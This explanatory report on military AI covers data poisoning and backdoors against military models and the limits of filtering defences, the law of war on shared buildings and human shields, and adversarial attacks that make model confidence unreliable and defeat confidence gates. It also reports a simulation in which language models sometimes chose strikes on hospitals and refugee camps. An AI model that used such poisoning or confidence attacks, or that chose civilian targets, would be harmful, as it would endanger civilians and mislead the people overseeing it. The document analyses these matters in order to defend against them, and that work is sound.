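Chinese military writers discuss such attacks openly. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, an article in the military newspaper PLA Daily advised attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power simultaneously. The attack on data includes feeding in junk data, adding corrupted examples, and changing how a vehicle looks to radar, heat sensors and cameras. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists backdoors among the techniques.

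These writings mix methods already in use, such as decoys and coatings, with ones that nobody has publicly seen a military carry out. They show what China's armed forces want to be able to do, but not whether they can do it. The same writers also worry about their own side. PLA Daily warned that commanders can come to depend on the technology, and recent Chinese guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data from start to finish.

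Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed more than 9,000 requests that the Chinese military published for companies in 2023 and 2024. Some ask for decision support that uses news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. Anyone who can publish a news story could supply an input to such a system. The researchers advise the United States to invest in deception, but they also warn that relying on AI to interpret world events could make crises harder to control. If invented stories have trained a system to treat American statements as often false, it may also give too little weight to a true statement that a military exercise is only an exercise.

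In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay on the West Point law blog *Articles of War*, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia, as a covert action with the president's approval and notice to Congress. Conti thinks the surest method is to use an engineer who works inside the rival's programme. Conti admits that rivals filter their data and monitor their models, and that poisoning would make errors more likely but not certain. Conti also admits that rivals could do the same to the United States, which relies heavily on open, commercial and foreign data.

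Conti wants the triggers to work only in narrow military situations, and the precise triggers in Souly and colleagues' work suggest that this may be possible. But the poisoning could still endanger civilians if the opponent reacts to its system's mistakes. Suppose a poisoned model labels American trucks as buses, and the opponent's soldiers find out after a few trucks get through. They may not be able to repair the model for months, so they stop trusting the label "bus". Real buses would then lose their protection, even though the attack altered no pictures of buses. Conti foresees that an enemy may go on using a damaged system and blame the United States for the civilians it kills.

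Poisoned data can also affect systems other than its target. Samuel White, a legal researcher in Singapore, points out in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026) that armies and civilians share and reuse much of the same data, and that engineers may never fully remove the poison from a trained model. The law of war applies once an armed conflict exists, but most data poisoning happens earlier. White looks to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that keeps principles of humanity in force where no specific rule applies, but concedes that most lawyers think it also requires an armed conflict.

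Another rule forbids states from coercing each other in matters that are theirs to decide. Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data* argues that whether data poisoning breaks this rule depends mainly on the outcome the attacker intends, and little on whether the data are public or private. On that reading, the rule gives little protection to a hospital that happens to use the same map.

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) see corrupting data as a military strategy that AI analysis makes possible, with potentially profound implications for civilians who use the data. They cite a report that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. If commercial models help an enemy choose targets, the data behind those models become worth corrupting, and far more civilians than soldiers depend on the same data. A false map entry that hides a depot from a missile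 crew could also send an ambulance to the wrong gate. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes the reverse, in which civilians' personal data help to build military targeting systems.

No government has publicly shown that an opponent poisoned one of its military models. A Breaking Defense (2026) opinion piece says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoning in its own systems. It criticizes the Pentagon for funding tools that detect fake pictures and sound, while the harder attacks happen earlier, in the models analysts use to sort real from fake. A well-made backdoor would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

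### What the defences miss

Hershkovitz concludes that no single defence reliably prevents poisoning, and the usual defences each have a different weakness. Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned ones but wrongly removes 0.1% of the rest. The filter would remove about 260,000 clean documents, a negligible loss, and leave two or three poisoned ones, too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. The attacker would need to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter.

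A filter can plausibly do that well against gibberish, but it might catch only half of the fluent articles with a false claim in the middle, and the attacker would then need just 500 of them. A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also start to remove true documents that look unusual, such as the only two that mention the clinic.

Robust training aims to limit how much any small number of examples can change the result. One version divides the training pictures into 101 sets, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If the group plants 20 false pictures, it can corrupt at most 20 classifiers, so a truck that would have been identified by 80 votes to 21 is still identified by at least 60 to 41. But each classifier learns from only about a hundredth of the data. If the army has only 300 pictures of real launchers, each classifier sees about three. Accuracy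 therefore falls most for the rare objects that an army most wants to find. And if rubber launchers outnumber real ones in the army's own pictures, most of the classifiers will learn to identify the wrong object.

Alber and colleagues tried checking the model's answers instead of its data. They compared medical statements with a curated database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments, and caught about 92% of the harmful passages. Going by their figures, about one in five flagged passages was harmless. This works for medicine because doctors have spent decades agreeing on such relationships, but no similar database lists what each building in a besieged town is for.

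Provenance, the recorded history of each item, helps an army clean up after it discovers false data. Once it learns that a clerk was selling false entries, it can find everything that clerk touched and remove it, or retrain a model without it. But provenance only shows where a claim came from, and a false claim can have an accurate history. The phone network did receive the decoy phone's signal, and the clerk did sign the entry. The record for Conti's engineer would show nothing wrong either. Provenance also gets lost as people copy, translate and summarise, so the summary that reaches the officer may carry none.

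Cross-checks between sources, such as comparing a radar image with a ship's track, catch many of the falsehoods that provenance checks miss. They depend on the sources being independent, which people easily misjudge. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same foundations, such as Wikipedia and scientific archives. An analyst who doubts a model's answer and looks it up may find the same false page that misled the model, and then trust the answer more. In the town, a phone call to the clinic is a better check than another search. The call would also catch a register that is wrong through neglect, as the American maps apparently were at Minab.

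Version histories record each change to a document or database, with its date and author. Suppose that in peacetime 60% of forged clinic entries are less than a month old, compared with 3% of genuine ones. A forged entry is then 20 times as likely to be new as a genuine one. If one entry in ten is forged, a new entry has a 69% chance of being forged. During a siege, however, doctors move out of damaged buildings and open clinics in schools and basements, so perhaps 30% of genuine entries are new as well. A forged entry is then only twice as likely to be new as a genuine one, and the chance that a new entry is forged falls to 18%.

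An army that kept using the peacetime figures would distrust the clinics that opened because of the fighting. A patient opponent could also avoid the test by registering a few false clinics a year ahead, or by changing an entry's history along with the entry itself. The army can guard against a rewritten history by keeping a dated copy of the register where the people who edit it can't reach it. That copy will list only the clinics that existed when it was made, so for any clinic that opened later the army has to send someone to look or ask.

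## How should a system treat a place that protected and legitimate targets share?

An army that inspects a newly opened clinic may find patients on the ground floor and rockets in the basement. The law of war governs what the army may do next, and software can help only if it describes the building in terms that fit that law.

### What the law requires of each side

The fullest statement of the rules is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel hasn't signed it. The treaty mainly covers wars between states. Many of its rules also bind armies as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as law. Customary law also applies to wars against armed groups.

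Under the basic rule of distinction, an army may direct attacks only at military objectives. A building becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The clinic's basement can meet both conditions while the rockets are there. Once the group has moved them out for good, the basement probably meets neither. A clinic also has special protection, which ends only after the attacker has given a warning and the other side has ignored it.

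Proportionality forbids even an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no number for "excessive". The test depends on what the army could expect beforehand, not on how many people died.

The army must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. For the clinic, that might mean hitting the vans on an empty road outside town.

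A defender must also, as far as feasible, keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and move civilians away from those objectives, and it may never use civilians as shields. An armed group that keeps rockets under a clinic breaks these rules. But under the Protocol, one side's breach does not release the other from its duties to civilians, so the attacking army still owes the patients the same care.

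### Ruses and perfidy

Much of the deception in war is lawful. The Protocol permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, which include rubber launchers and striped trucks. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing anyone this way. A fighter commits perfidy by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian to get close enough to shoot.

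A weapons store with an ambulance parked outside is a harder case. If the group only wants the army to leave its rockets alone, the trick may not count as perfidy, because it doesn't itself kill anyone. It can still break other rules. Painting a red cross on the store misuses the emblem whether or not anyone gets hurt, and bringing in real patients to protect the rockets is shielding. The decoy phones that the Pentagon wants could be a ruse or perfidy, depending on how they are used. Phones that make an empty barracks look busy are probably a ruse, but phones that make an advancing squad look like families, so that it can open fire first, seem much closer to perfidy.

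The ban on misusing the emblem keeps it reliable for everyone who depends on it. Suppose a town has ten clinics and 20 weapons stores, and every clinic has a red cross on its roof. As long as no store has one, a red cross means a clinic. If the group paints red crosses on five stores, a third of the marked buildings are stores. Soldiers now have a reason to doubt all ten clinics, even though the doctors have done nothing differently.

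### How much doubt is too much?

When an army can't tell whether a house, a school or a place of worship is in military use, the Protocol requires it to presume that the building is not. When it can't tell whether a person is a civilian, it must treat that person as one.

The Pentagon rejected a presumption of civilian status until 2023, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. Academics and politicians criticised this severely. Since July 2023 the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available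 information indicates that they are military objectives.

The new wording still lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they decide in good faith and have taken feasible precautions. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. How sure a commander should be depends on things like the time available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, and the danger to the commander's own forces. The manual requires "feasible precautions", while the Protocol requires all feasible ones. Under the manual, civilians take direct part in the fighting if they contribute "effectively and substantially" to the enemy's ability to fight, a definition critics consider too broad.

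Others thought the Pentagon had gone too far. A critical post in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series questions whether the presumption is customary law and whether adopting it was wise. According to the American Society's note, such critics worry that a presumption could make US forces too cautious.

A score from software can't replace this test. In the town where a fifth of the buildings are weapons stores, a building with vans outside at night scored 67%. Suppose that two-thirds of the buildings in one street are weapons stores, and nobody has observed anything at the house on the corner. That house also scores 67%, but the army only knows about its neighbours, whereas it has information about the first building itself. In a similar example in the manual, attacking someone known only to be a man of military age would rest on speculation and could not be justified. A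 decision support system should therefore show how much of a score comes from evidence about the particular building and how much from the kind of place it is in.

Presumptions also need people to apply them. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the military's "civilian environment teams". Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up civilian-protection work. According to Rose and Allam (2026), the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since these cuts, and the reaction may lead to a partial restoration of the programme. Some of those people might have died even with the programme in place, but a military with fewer staff tracking clinics and schools will find it harder to notice when its software is wrong about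 one.

### Several uses at once

Many classifiers give each building a set of scores that must add up to 1, so one score can rise only if another falls. That works if a building is either a weapons store or a clinic. If it can be both, any evidence of rockets also counts as evidence against patients being there.

The fix is to estimate each combination of uses separately. Two buildings can then have the same chance of holding rockets and be very different places to attack:

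| | Store only | Clinic only | Both | Chance of rockets | Chance of a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Building B | 5% | 30% | 65% | 70% | 95% |

If a working clinic has 20 patients inside, the army should expect an average of six patients in building A and 19 in building B. Better evidence might settle the decision about building A either way. But proof that building B holds rockets would leave most of the officer's problem unresolved, because the patients would almost certainly still be there.

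Uses also change with the time of day. Suppose the clinic holds 60 people from 8:00 to 16:00 and four for the rest of the day. The daily average is about 23, which is wrong at every hour. An army would need the timetable, not just the average, to see that a strike at 3:00 would endanger four people and one at noon would endanger 60.

A more useful record keeps a separate line for each use. For the building by the market it might look like this:

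| Use | Evidence | Last confirmed | Hours | People present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, ground floor | Register entry from the health office; phone call with a doctor | 2 days ago | 8:00 to 16:00 | About 60 by day, 4 at night |
| Rocket store, basement | Drone video of vans; one informant | 9 days ago | Deliveries after 22:00 | Unknown |
| Shelter, basement corridor | Remark by an aid worker | 3 days ago | Nights with shelling | Unknown |

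New evidence for one line does not change the others. The officer can also see that the evidence for rockets is nine days old and that nobody has counted the people in the corridor. The software must keep "unknown" distinct from zero, because a zero in an empty field would make the corridor appear empty.

The dates matter because information about a building can go out of date. Suppose 3% of the buildings in a besieged town change their use every day. The chance that a given building hasn't changed is 81% after a week and 40% after a month. To keep that chance above 90%, the army has to check the building every three days. In a quiet town where 0.1% change each day, a check every three months would be enough. The American manual lists reviewing approved targets "at reasonable intervals" among its precautions, and this kind of calculation is one way to decide what is reasonable. It would also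 have flagged old entries such as the maps that apparently misled American forces at Minab.

Internet filters have the same problem, because one server can host thousands of websites at a single numerical address. In 2004 a US federal court struck down a Pennsylvania law that made internet providers block websites containing child abuse images. Many providers had blocked whole addresses, and in trying to block fewer than 400 websites they had cut off more than a million innocent ones. A filter that also reads the website's name can block one site without blocking the others at that address, much as an army that knows which floor the rockets are on may have options other than destroying the building. People who run harmful sites can also deliberately choose a crowded address, so that blocking it cuts off more innocent ones.

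Data centres can raise this problem in war, since the same building may hold an army's files and a hospital's. Articles listed on Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page discuss Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres and the legal justifications each side has offered.

### The Amiriyah shelter

Before dawn on 13 February 1991, during the air war against Iraq, two American F-117 aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Both bombs hit where the pilots aimed them. Iraq had built the building as a public air-raid shelter during its war with Iran. Hundreds of people were sleeping inside, and more than 400 civilians died.

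American planners had listed the Amiriyah building as a command post. They cited radio signals from the site, a camouflaged roof, fencing, military vehicles and, according to histories of the war, a source inside Iraq who had been right before. Iraq denied any military use, and foreign reporters who went in that morning saw no sign of one. American officials maintained that Iraqi intelligence was using part of the building. The dispute has never been fully settled. Iraq may have deliberately used civilians to shield a military site, the two may have shared the building without any such intent, or it may have been only a shelter.

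The outcome depended less on whether the building was a command post than on whether civilians were inside. The Pentagon said it had not known that they were. Its analysts had worked hard on the first question, but evidence of a command post was almost no help in determining whether families slept there. Even if the analysts were right about the command post, the strike killed 400 people whom they had not counted.

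A system with one label per building would have made this mistake easier, because changing the label from "shelter" to "command post" deletes the record of the shelter. If the system lists each use separately, the shelter stays on record until somebody has evidence that people stopped using it. The building was a public shelter in a city under nightly bombing, and its entry for people present at night would have been "unknown". An occupancy model trained on offices would have been worse than no model, because it would have predicted that the building was empty at night.

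Lawyers also disagreed about warnings. Under the Protocol, a civil defence shelter loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. Neither the United States nor Iraq was a party to the treaty in 1991. Middle East Watch, now part of Human Rights Watch, argued that the United States still owed the people inside a warning because the Pentagon knew the building had once been a shelter. A warning would have taken away the attackers' surprise and given any Iraqi officers time to leave. But the attackers could also have checked their evidence by using drones or satellites to see who came out. The American manual now lists such warnings as one way to verify a target.

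### Do shields count in full?

Suppose the army is certain that the armed group has forced families to stay beside a rocket launcher. Lawyers disagree about how much weight these involuntary shields should have in the proportionality judgment.

One view is that they count like any other civilians. They are victims of the group's crime, and the Protocol explicitly preserves the attacker's duties after a defender breaks the ban on shields. The other view gives the defender's conduct some weight. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that judgments about excessive harm must allow for the fact that shielding raises casualties, and Britain's 2004 military manual treats a defender's decision to put civilians at risk as a factor in the attacker's favour. People who hold this view accept that the proportionality rule still applies. They think that the word "excessive" leaves room to consider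 who caused the danger. (Voluntary shields are a separate dispute, because some lawyers think that people who choose to block an attack are taking part in the fighting.)

The Pentagon has moved between these positions. Under its 2015 manual, harm to human shields did not bar an attack. Savage reported in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that the Pentagon revised the manual in 2016 after critics called parts of it wrong or dangerous. According to Defence Online (2016), the revised text makes clear that human shields are generally civilians whom the proportionality rule protects.

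People who would give the deaths of human shields less weight often argue from incentives. If every shield counts in full, a group that ignores the law can protect its launcher by forcing civilians to stay beside it, and other groups will copy it. This is a serious argument, similar to the Pentagon's old case against presuming civilian status. But a partial discount may not deter the group. Suppose the army would call off a strike on the launcher if it expected more than five civilian deaths, and that everyone beside the launcher would die. The group needs six shields if each counts in full and 11 if each counts as half, and a group that can force six people to stay can probably force 11. If it miscounts and brings ten, the strike goes ahead and all ten die.

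Shields would be useless for stopping strikes only if harm to them were given zero weight, and then the proportionality rule would not protect the families at all. Even then, a group might keep using shields because it can gain from their deaths. After the civilian deaths at Amiriyah, American commanders sharply cut back their attacks on central Baghdad.

Giving human shields less weight also creates a reason for an attacking army to call people shields. In a crowded town, thousands of people live near something military, and aerial images can't show what an armed group intended. A family living next to a launcher looks the same whether fighters forced it to stay or it had nowhere else to go. Both sides of the debate over discounting are predicting how armed groups and armies will behave, with little data to test either prediction.

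Software should not silently decide whether suspected human shields deserve less weight. If it halves the number of people present because it suspects shielding, the officer sees "5" when there are ten people. It should report ten and separately list any evidence that an armed group moved them there. A commander who thinks they deserve less weight then has to make that decision openly, and a lawyer can challenge it.

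### Can software help to judge proportionality?

Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* against reducing proportionality to arithmetic. Dorsey's main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which some militaries set as policy. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, a commander may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. The law requires a fresh judgment in each case, but a fixed number can become a quota that nobody thinks about. Dorsey expects AI to make this worse by supplying more estimates, faster, with an appearance of precision.

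Dorsey describes anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgments towards it. Suppose the software estimates four deaths at the clinic at night, and an aid worker then reports that families have started sleeping in the basement. A commander who had not seen the estimate might guess 50 deaths, while one who had might raise it only to 15.

An armed group can also exploit a casualty cut-off, much as it can exploit a score threshold. If strikes with more than ten expected deaths go to a higher headquarters, the group can delay them by keeping 11 people near each launcher.

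Software can carry a probability that someone staged the evidence, and it can report a range instead of a single figure, so Dorsey goes too far in suggesting that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty or deception. The objection is strongest against software that decides whether civilian harm is excessive, because that means comparing lives with military advantage, and no data set contains the right answer. It is weaker against software that estimates how many people are in a building, because commanders have to assume some number anyway. At Amiriyah they assumed roughly zero, and even a poor estimate that showed its range and sources would have been better. Anchoring remains a problem, which is a good reason for such software to show "between 4 and 80" when the evidence supports nothing narrower.

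Daniel Trusilo and David Danks, in *Artificial Intelligence and Humanitarian Obligations* (2023), want armies to use AI to find and protect relief work. Aid organisations already tell armies where they operate, but through improvised channels that often fail. Trusilo and Danks propose an interface that would let these organisations feed information directly into armies' AI surveillance systems.

Mistakes in a list of protected sites usually do less harm than mistakes in a target list. If the list wrongly marks a warehouse as an aid depot, the army spares a warehouse it could have attacked. An armed group could exploit this by registering its stores as aid depots, so the army would still need to check entries. A false entry could do more harm if it led soldiers to distrust the real ones. Aid organisations also have to trust whoever receives the list. In Syria, aircraft hit several hospitals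 whose coordinates the United Nations had passed to Russia to protect them.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, is concerned with an earlier step, which is making sure that the target is what the army thinks it is. Wolf divides the process into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies to each:

1. Lawyers and commanders decide which class of people or objects they may attack, such as members of an armed group.
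2. The army chooses a method for sorting people or objects into that class, such as software or soldiers on the ground.
3. It chooses the features to sort by.
4. It classifies each person or object.
5. If it doesn't know where a target is, it identifies and locates that target.

A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform only has to classify the person. When software flags a name from a database, the army must also find that person later. Suppose 90% of the people it flags really are fighters, 90% of the phones it follows are still with their owners, and 90% of the locations are current. If these errors are independent, only 73% of the strikes would be aimed at a fighter who is actually there, although a test of the classifier alone would give 90%.

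Careful work at one stage can't make up for carelessness at another. Wolf imagines an army that gathers excellent evidence that a particular factory is a military objective, then bombs from so high that it hits a similar civilian factory instead. In 1999 NATO struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building. The same reasoning would apply to the labels a system uses for shared buildings. If engineers let a building be labeled a store or a clinic but never both, they have made an error at the third stage or earlier that no operator can correct at the fourth.

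Wolf accepts that verification has military drawbacks. Operators who are given more time process fewer targets, and demanding more accuracy lets more real ones escape. The treaty's word "feasible" allows an army to consider these drawbacks alongside the number of civilians a precaution would save. An army short of drones may not have to watch the clinic for a week, but it would struggle to argue that phoning the doctors is not feasible.

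### A test of language models

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measures which targets language models choose in a simulated air war between invented countries. Each run had six nations, all controlled by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. In each turn, a nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a railway station or a power plant, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Three models played 30 runs each.

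| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

At least one nation chose a civilian strike in 2.5% of the first four turns and in 25% of the last five. The setting also affected some choices. Gemini 2.5 chose 82% more dual-use strikes when the prompt placed the same war in the Middle East rather than the South China Sea.

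Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns make at most 252 choices per run, and picking at random from the menu would produce about 43 civilian strikes. The models therefore avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a commander would want no civilian strikes. Drinkall notes that half of the menu was strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that the study has no human players for comparison. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

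The menu also labelled every target plainly and described the hospital strike as ending emergency care for the area, so the test measured whether models would choose an obviously protected target, not whether they could recognise one. The dual-use results are closer to the case of the clinic by the market. The three models chose dual-use strikes at about the same rate, with differences small enough to be chance. But the menu didn't estimate how many people were in the railway station or what the army would gain by destroying it, so the models had no basis for judging proportionality. A more relevant test would describe a building with two uses, provide sources of different ages, offer another look at the building as an action, and count how often models looked again before striking.

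## Can a model's confidence be trusted when someone is manipulating its inputs?

If an officer rechecks a building only when the software reports low confidence, an opponent has a reason to make the software give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### From a score to a probability

The last step of a typical classifier produces one number for each label, and these numbers can be any size. Suppose the building by the market gets 2.6 for "store", 0.7 for "clinic" and 0 for "empty". A formula called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total:

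store: 13.5 / 16.5 = 0.82

clinic: 2.0 / 16.5 = 0.12

empty: 1.0 / 16.5 = 0.06

Softmax makes any three numbers add up to 1, so these fractions can add up to 1 without being accurate probabilities. The 0.82 is useful as a probability only if about 82% of the buildings that get this score for "store" are stores. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration.

To measure it, engineers take cases whose answers they know, sort them into groups by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. For 200 buildings, the result might look like this:

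| Buildings in the group | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| 60 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 40 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5 percentage points.

Engineers can reduce a model's overconfidence by dividing all its scores by a fixed number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 would lower "store" from 0.82 to 0.60 without changing which label comes first. Engineers choose the number that works best on examples they held back from training, so the calibration comes from outside the model, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out.

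A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. In a town where 20% of buildings are stores, a model that labels every building "not a store" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also measure how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. This score, called AUROC, is 1 if right answers always get higher confidence and 0.5 if confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right from wrong. Accuracy is also distinct from calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

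All these measurements depend on the cases as well as the model. Suppose a model labels 100 buildings "clinic" with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are clinics. The other ten are stores with an ambulance parked outside. The armed group notices that these stores survive and parks ambulances outside 80 more. The model labels those "clinic" with 90% confidence too, but now only 90 of the 180 buildings are clinics. The original test was accurate, as with the trucks under the tarpaulin, but the group has since changed the cases.

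Engineers can correct a model's confidence for some changes, such as a change in how common each type of building is. Suppose half the buildings in the training data were stores, but only a fifth of those in the town are. If the model gives a probability of 82% for "store", the odds are about 4.6 to 1. The overall odds of a store were 1 to 1 in the training data and are 1 to 4 in the town, so the corrected odds are a quarter as large, which gives a probability of 53%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes methods that estimate the new share of each label without anyone checking the buildings. These methods assume that stores look the same as they did in the training data, and a disguise breaks that assumption.

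### Chance, missing data and manipulation

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from chance. If vans visit both stores and bakeries at night, a thousand more pictures of vans won't show whether this building is a store or a bakery. Other uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from a lack of data. A model that has only seen clinics in permanent buildings may do badly on a clinic in a shipping container, and a few hundred pictures of such clinics would probably fix much of that. Manipulation is a third source of uncertainty, and it can be present even when the picture is sharp and the model has seen thousands like it.

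Standard methods measure uncertainty that comes from ambiguity between labels or from gaps in the training data. A softmax score shows how clearly one label beats the others. A deep ensemble averages several models trained separately, usually on the same data, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one model many times with random parts switched off. With the last two methods, the predictions tend to vary more when the training data contained little relevant information.

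Suppose five models classify a clinic in a shipping container and give "clinic" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The spread is a useful warning. But when the same models classify a weapons store with an ambulance outside, all five give "clinic" a probability of about 0.95. They agree because they all learned from pictures in which ambulances stood outside clinics, and such uncertainty estimates are lowest for the kinds of cases a model has seen most often.

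An unusual disguise may trigger a warning by making an ensemble of models disagree, as might happen with Russia's striped trucks, which look unlike most training pictures. But averaging the models' predictions can't show whether an ambulance is being used by medics or by a group that stole it. That takes information from outside the picture, such as how many ambulances the group has stolen.

### Attacks on confidence alone

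An attacker can also make a model's confidence unreliable without changing its answers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) was an early demonstration. An image model in effect draws boundaries between labels, and a picture far from any boundary gets high confidence. The attack slightly modified each picture, moving correctly labelled pictures towards a boundary and mislabelled ones further away. If a change altered the label, the attack halved the change and tried again.

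One model, EfficientNet, classified 77.67% of 50,000 images correctly both before and after an attack, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. Before it, answers with high confidence were more likely to be right. Afterwards, almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong, although no pixel had changed by more than 0.5% of the brightness range. Since about 22% of the model's answers were wrong in total, the attack had placed nearly all its mistakes among its most confident answers.

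That attacker had a full copy of the model. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who could see only the model's labels and used ten other models as stand-ins, with changes to the inputs up to ten times as large. The model's error rate, averaged over every possible confidence threshold, rose from 6.9% to 30%. Ensembles did somewhat better than single models. In a similar test, this averaged error rate rose from 6.4% to 38% for an ensemble of five models and from 7.0% to 46% for a single model of the same design.

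The attacker must know which of the model's answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this a weakness for large-scale attacks, but it would be less of an obstacle to an armed group, which knows what is in its own buildings.

Later researchers split such attacks by direction, according to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). Like ambiguity-increasing deception, an under-confidence attack makes a model unsure, so more cases go to analysts. An over-confidence attack makes it sure, as in misleading deception. Another version gives each input a random level of confidence. This does less damage, but the resulting spread of confidence levels looks more natural and is harder to notice.

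Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four models that answer questions about pictures, changing each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The attacks had to leave the written answer unchanged, character for character. The researchers tested seven ways of reading confidence from inside a model, including the probabilities of the words in its answer.

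On ordinary pictures, the typical ranking score was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower. The score fell below 0.5 in 83 of 84 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure, which means that wrong answers usually got higher confidence than right ones. An attacker who didn't know the right answers and just reversed the model's original confidence lowered the score to between 0.26 and 0.46 on the two measures that allowed a fair test.

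They also built a gate like the officer's rule, which accepts confident answers and rejects the rest. On ordinary pictures it let through 10% of the wrong answers. Under attack it let through up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In the worst example, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74% to 18%. When the attack targeted the gate directly, the system was less accurate than one that accepted every answer, for all four models on all three question sets.

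A second, separately trained model that judged each answer helped only when the attacker had no access to it. Its average ranking score was 0.66 on ordinary pictures, 0.57 when the attacker had no access, 0.48 when the attacker could see its scores, and 0.29 when the attacker had a full copy of it. An army therefore has a reason to keep its checking model secret, though the check is weak even then.

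These attacks need a full copy of the answering model and a new calculation for every picture, and they don't transfer to other models. Saving the pictures as heavily compressed files removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the attacker's room to move the score. The test didn't include methods that ask a model the same question many times. The armed group can't edit a drone's video, but it controls every pixel in a photograph that its fake informant sends. If the army has built its software on a model that anyone can download, the group may also have a copy.

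Defences are less developed. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates a guaranteed upper limit on how far a medical image classifier's confidence can drift from its accuracy, as long as changes to the image stay within a set size. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that software for detecting altered inputs often fails once the attacker knows about it, even if it works against a fixed attack. Such software therefore needs harder tests than it often gets.

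### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction doesn't need a model's probabilities to be right. It uses the model's record on known cases to decide which labels it can safely rule out, and returns a set of the labels that remain. An army that wanted the set to contain the true label 90% of the time would follow these steps:

1. Engineers take 99 buildings whose use soldiers have confirmed, and which played no part in training the model.
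2. They give each building an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A clinic that got 0.30 for "clinic" has an error score of 0.70.
3. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that it is 0.80.
4. For a new building, the software works out an error score for every possible label and keeps those at 0.80 or below. In other words, it keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.20.

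The building by the market got 0.82 for "store", 0.12 for "clinic" and 0.06 for "empty", so its set contains only "store". A building with 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 would get the set "store or clinic".

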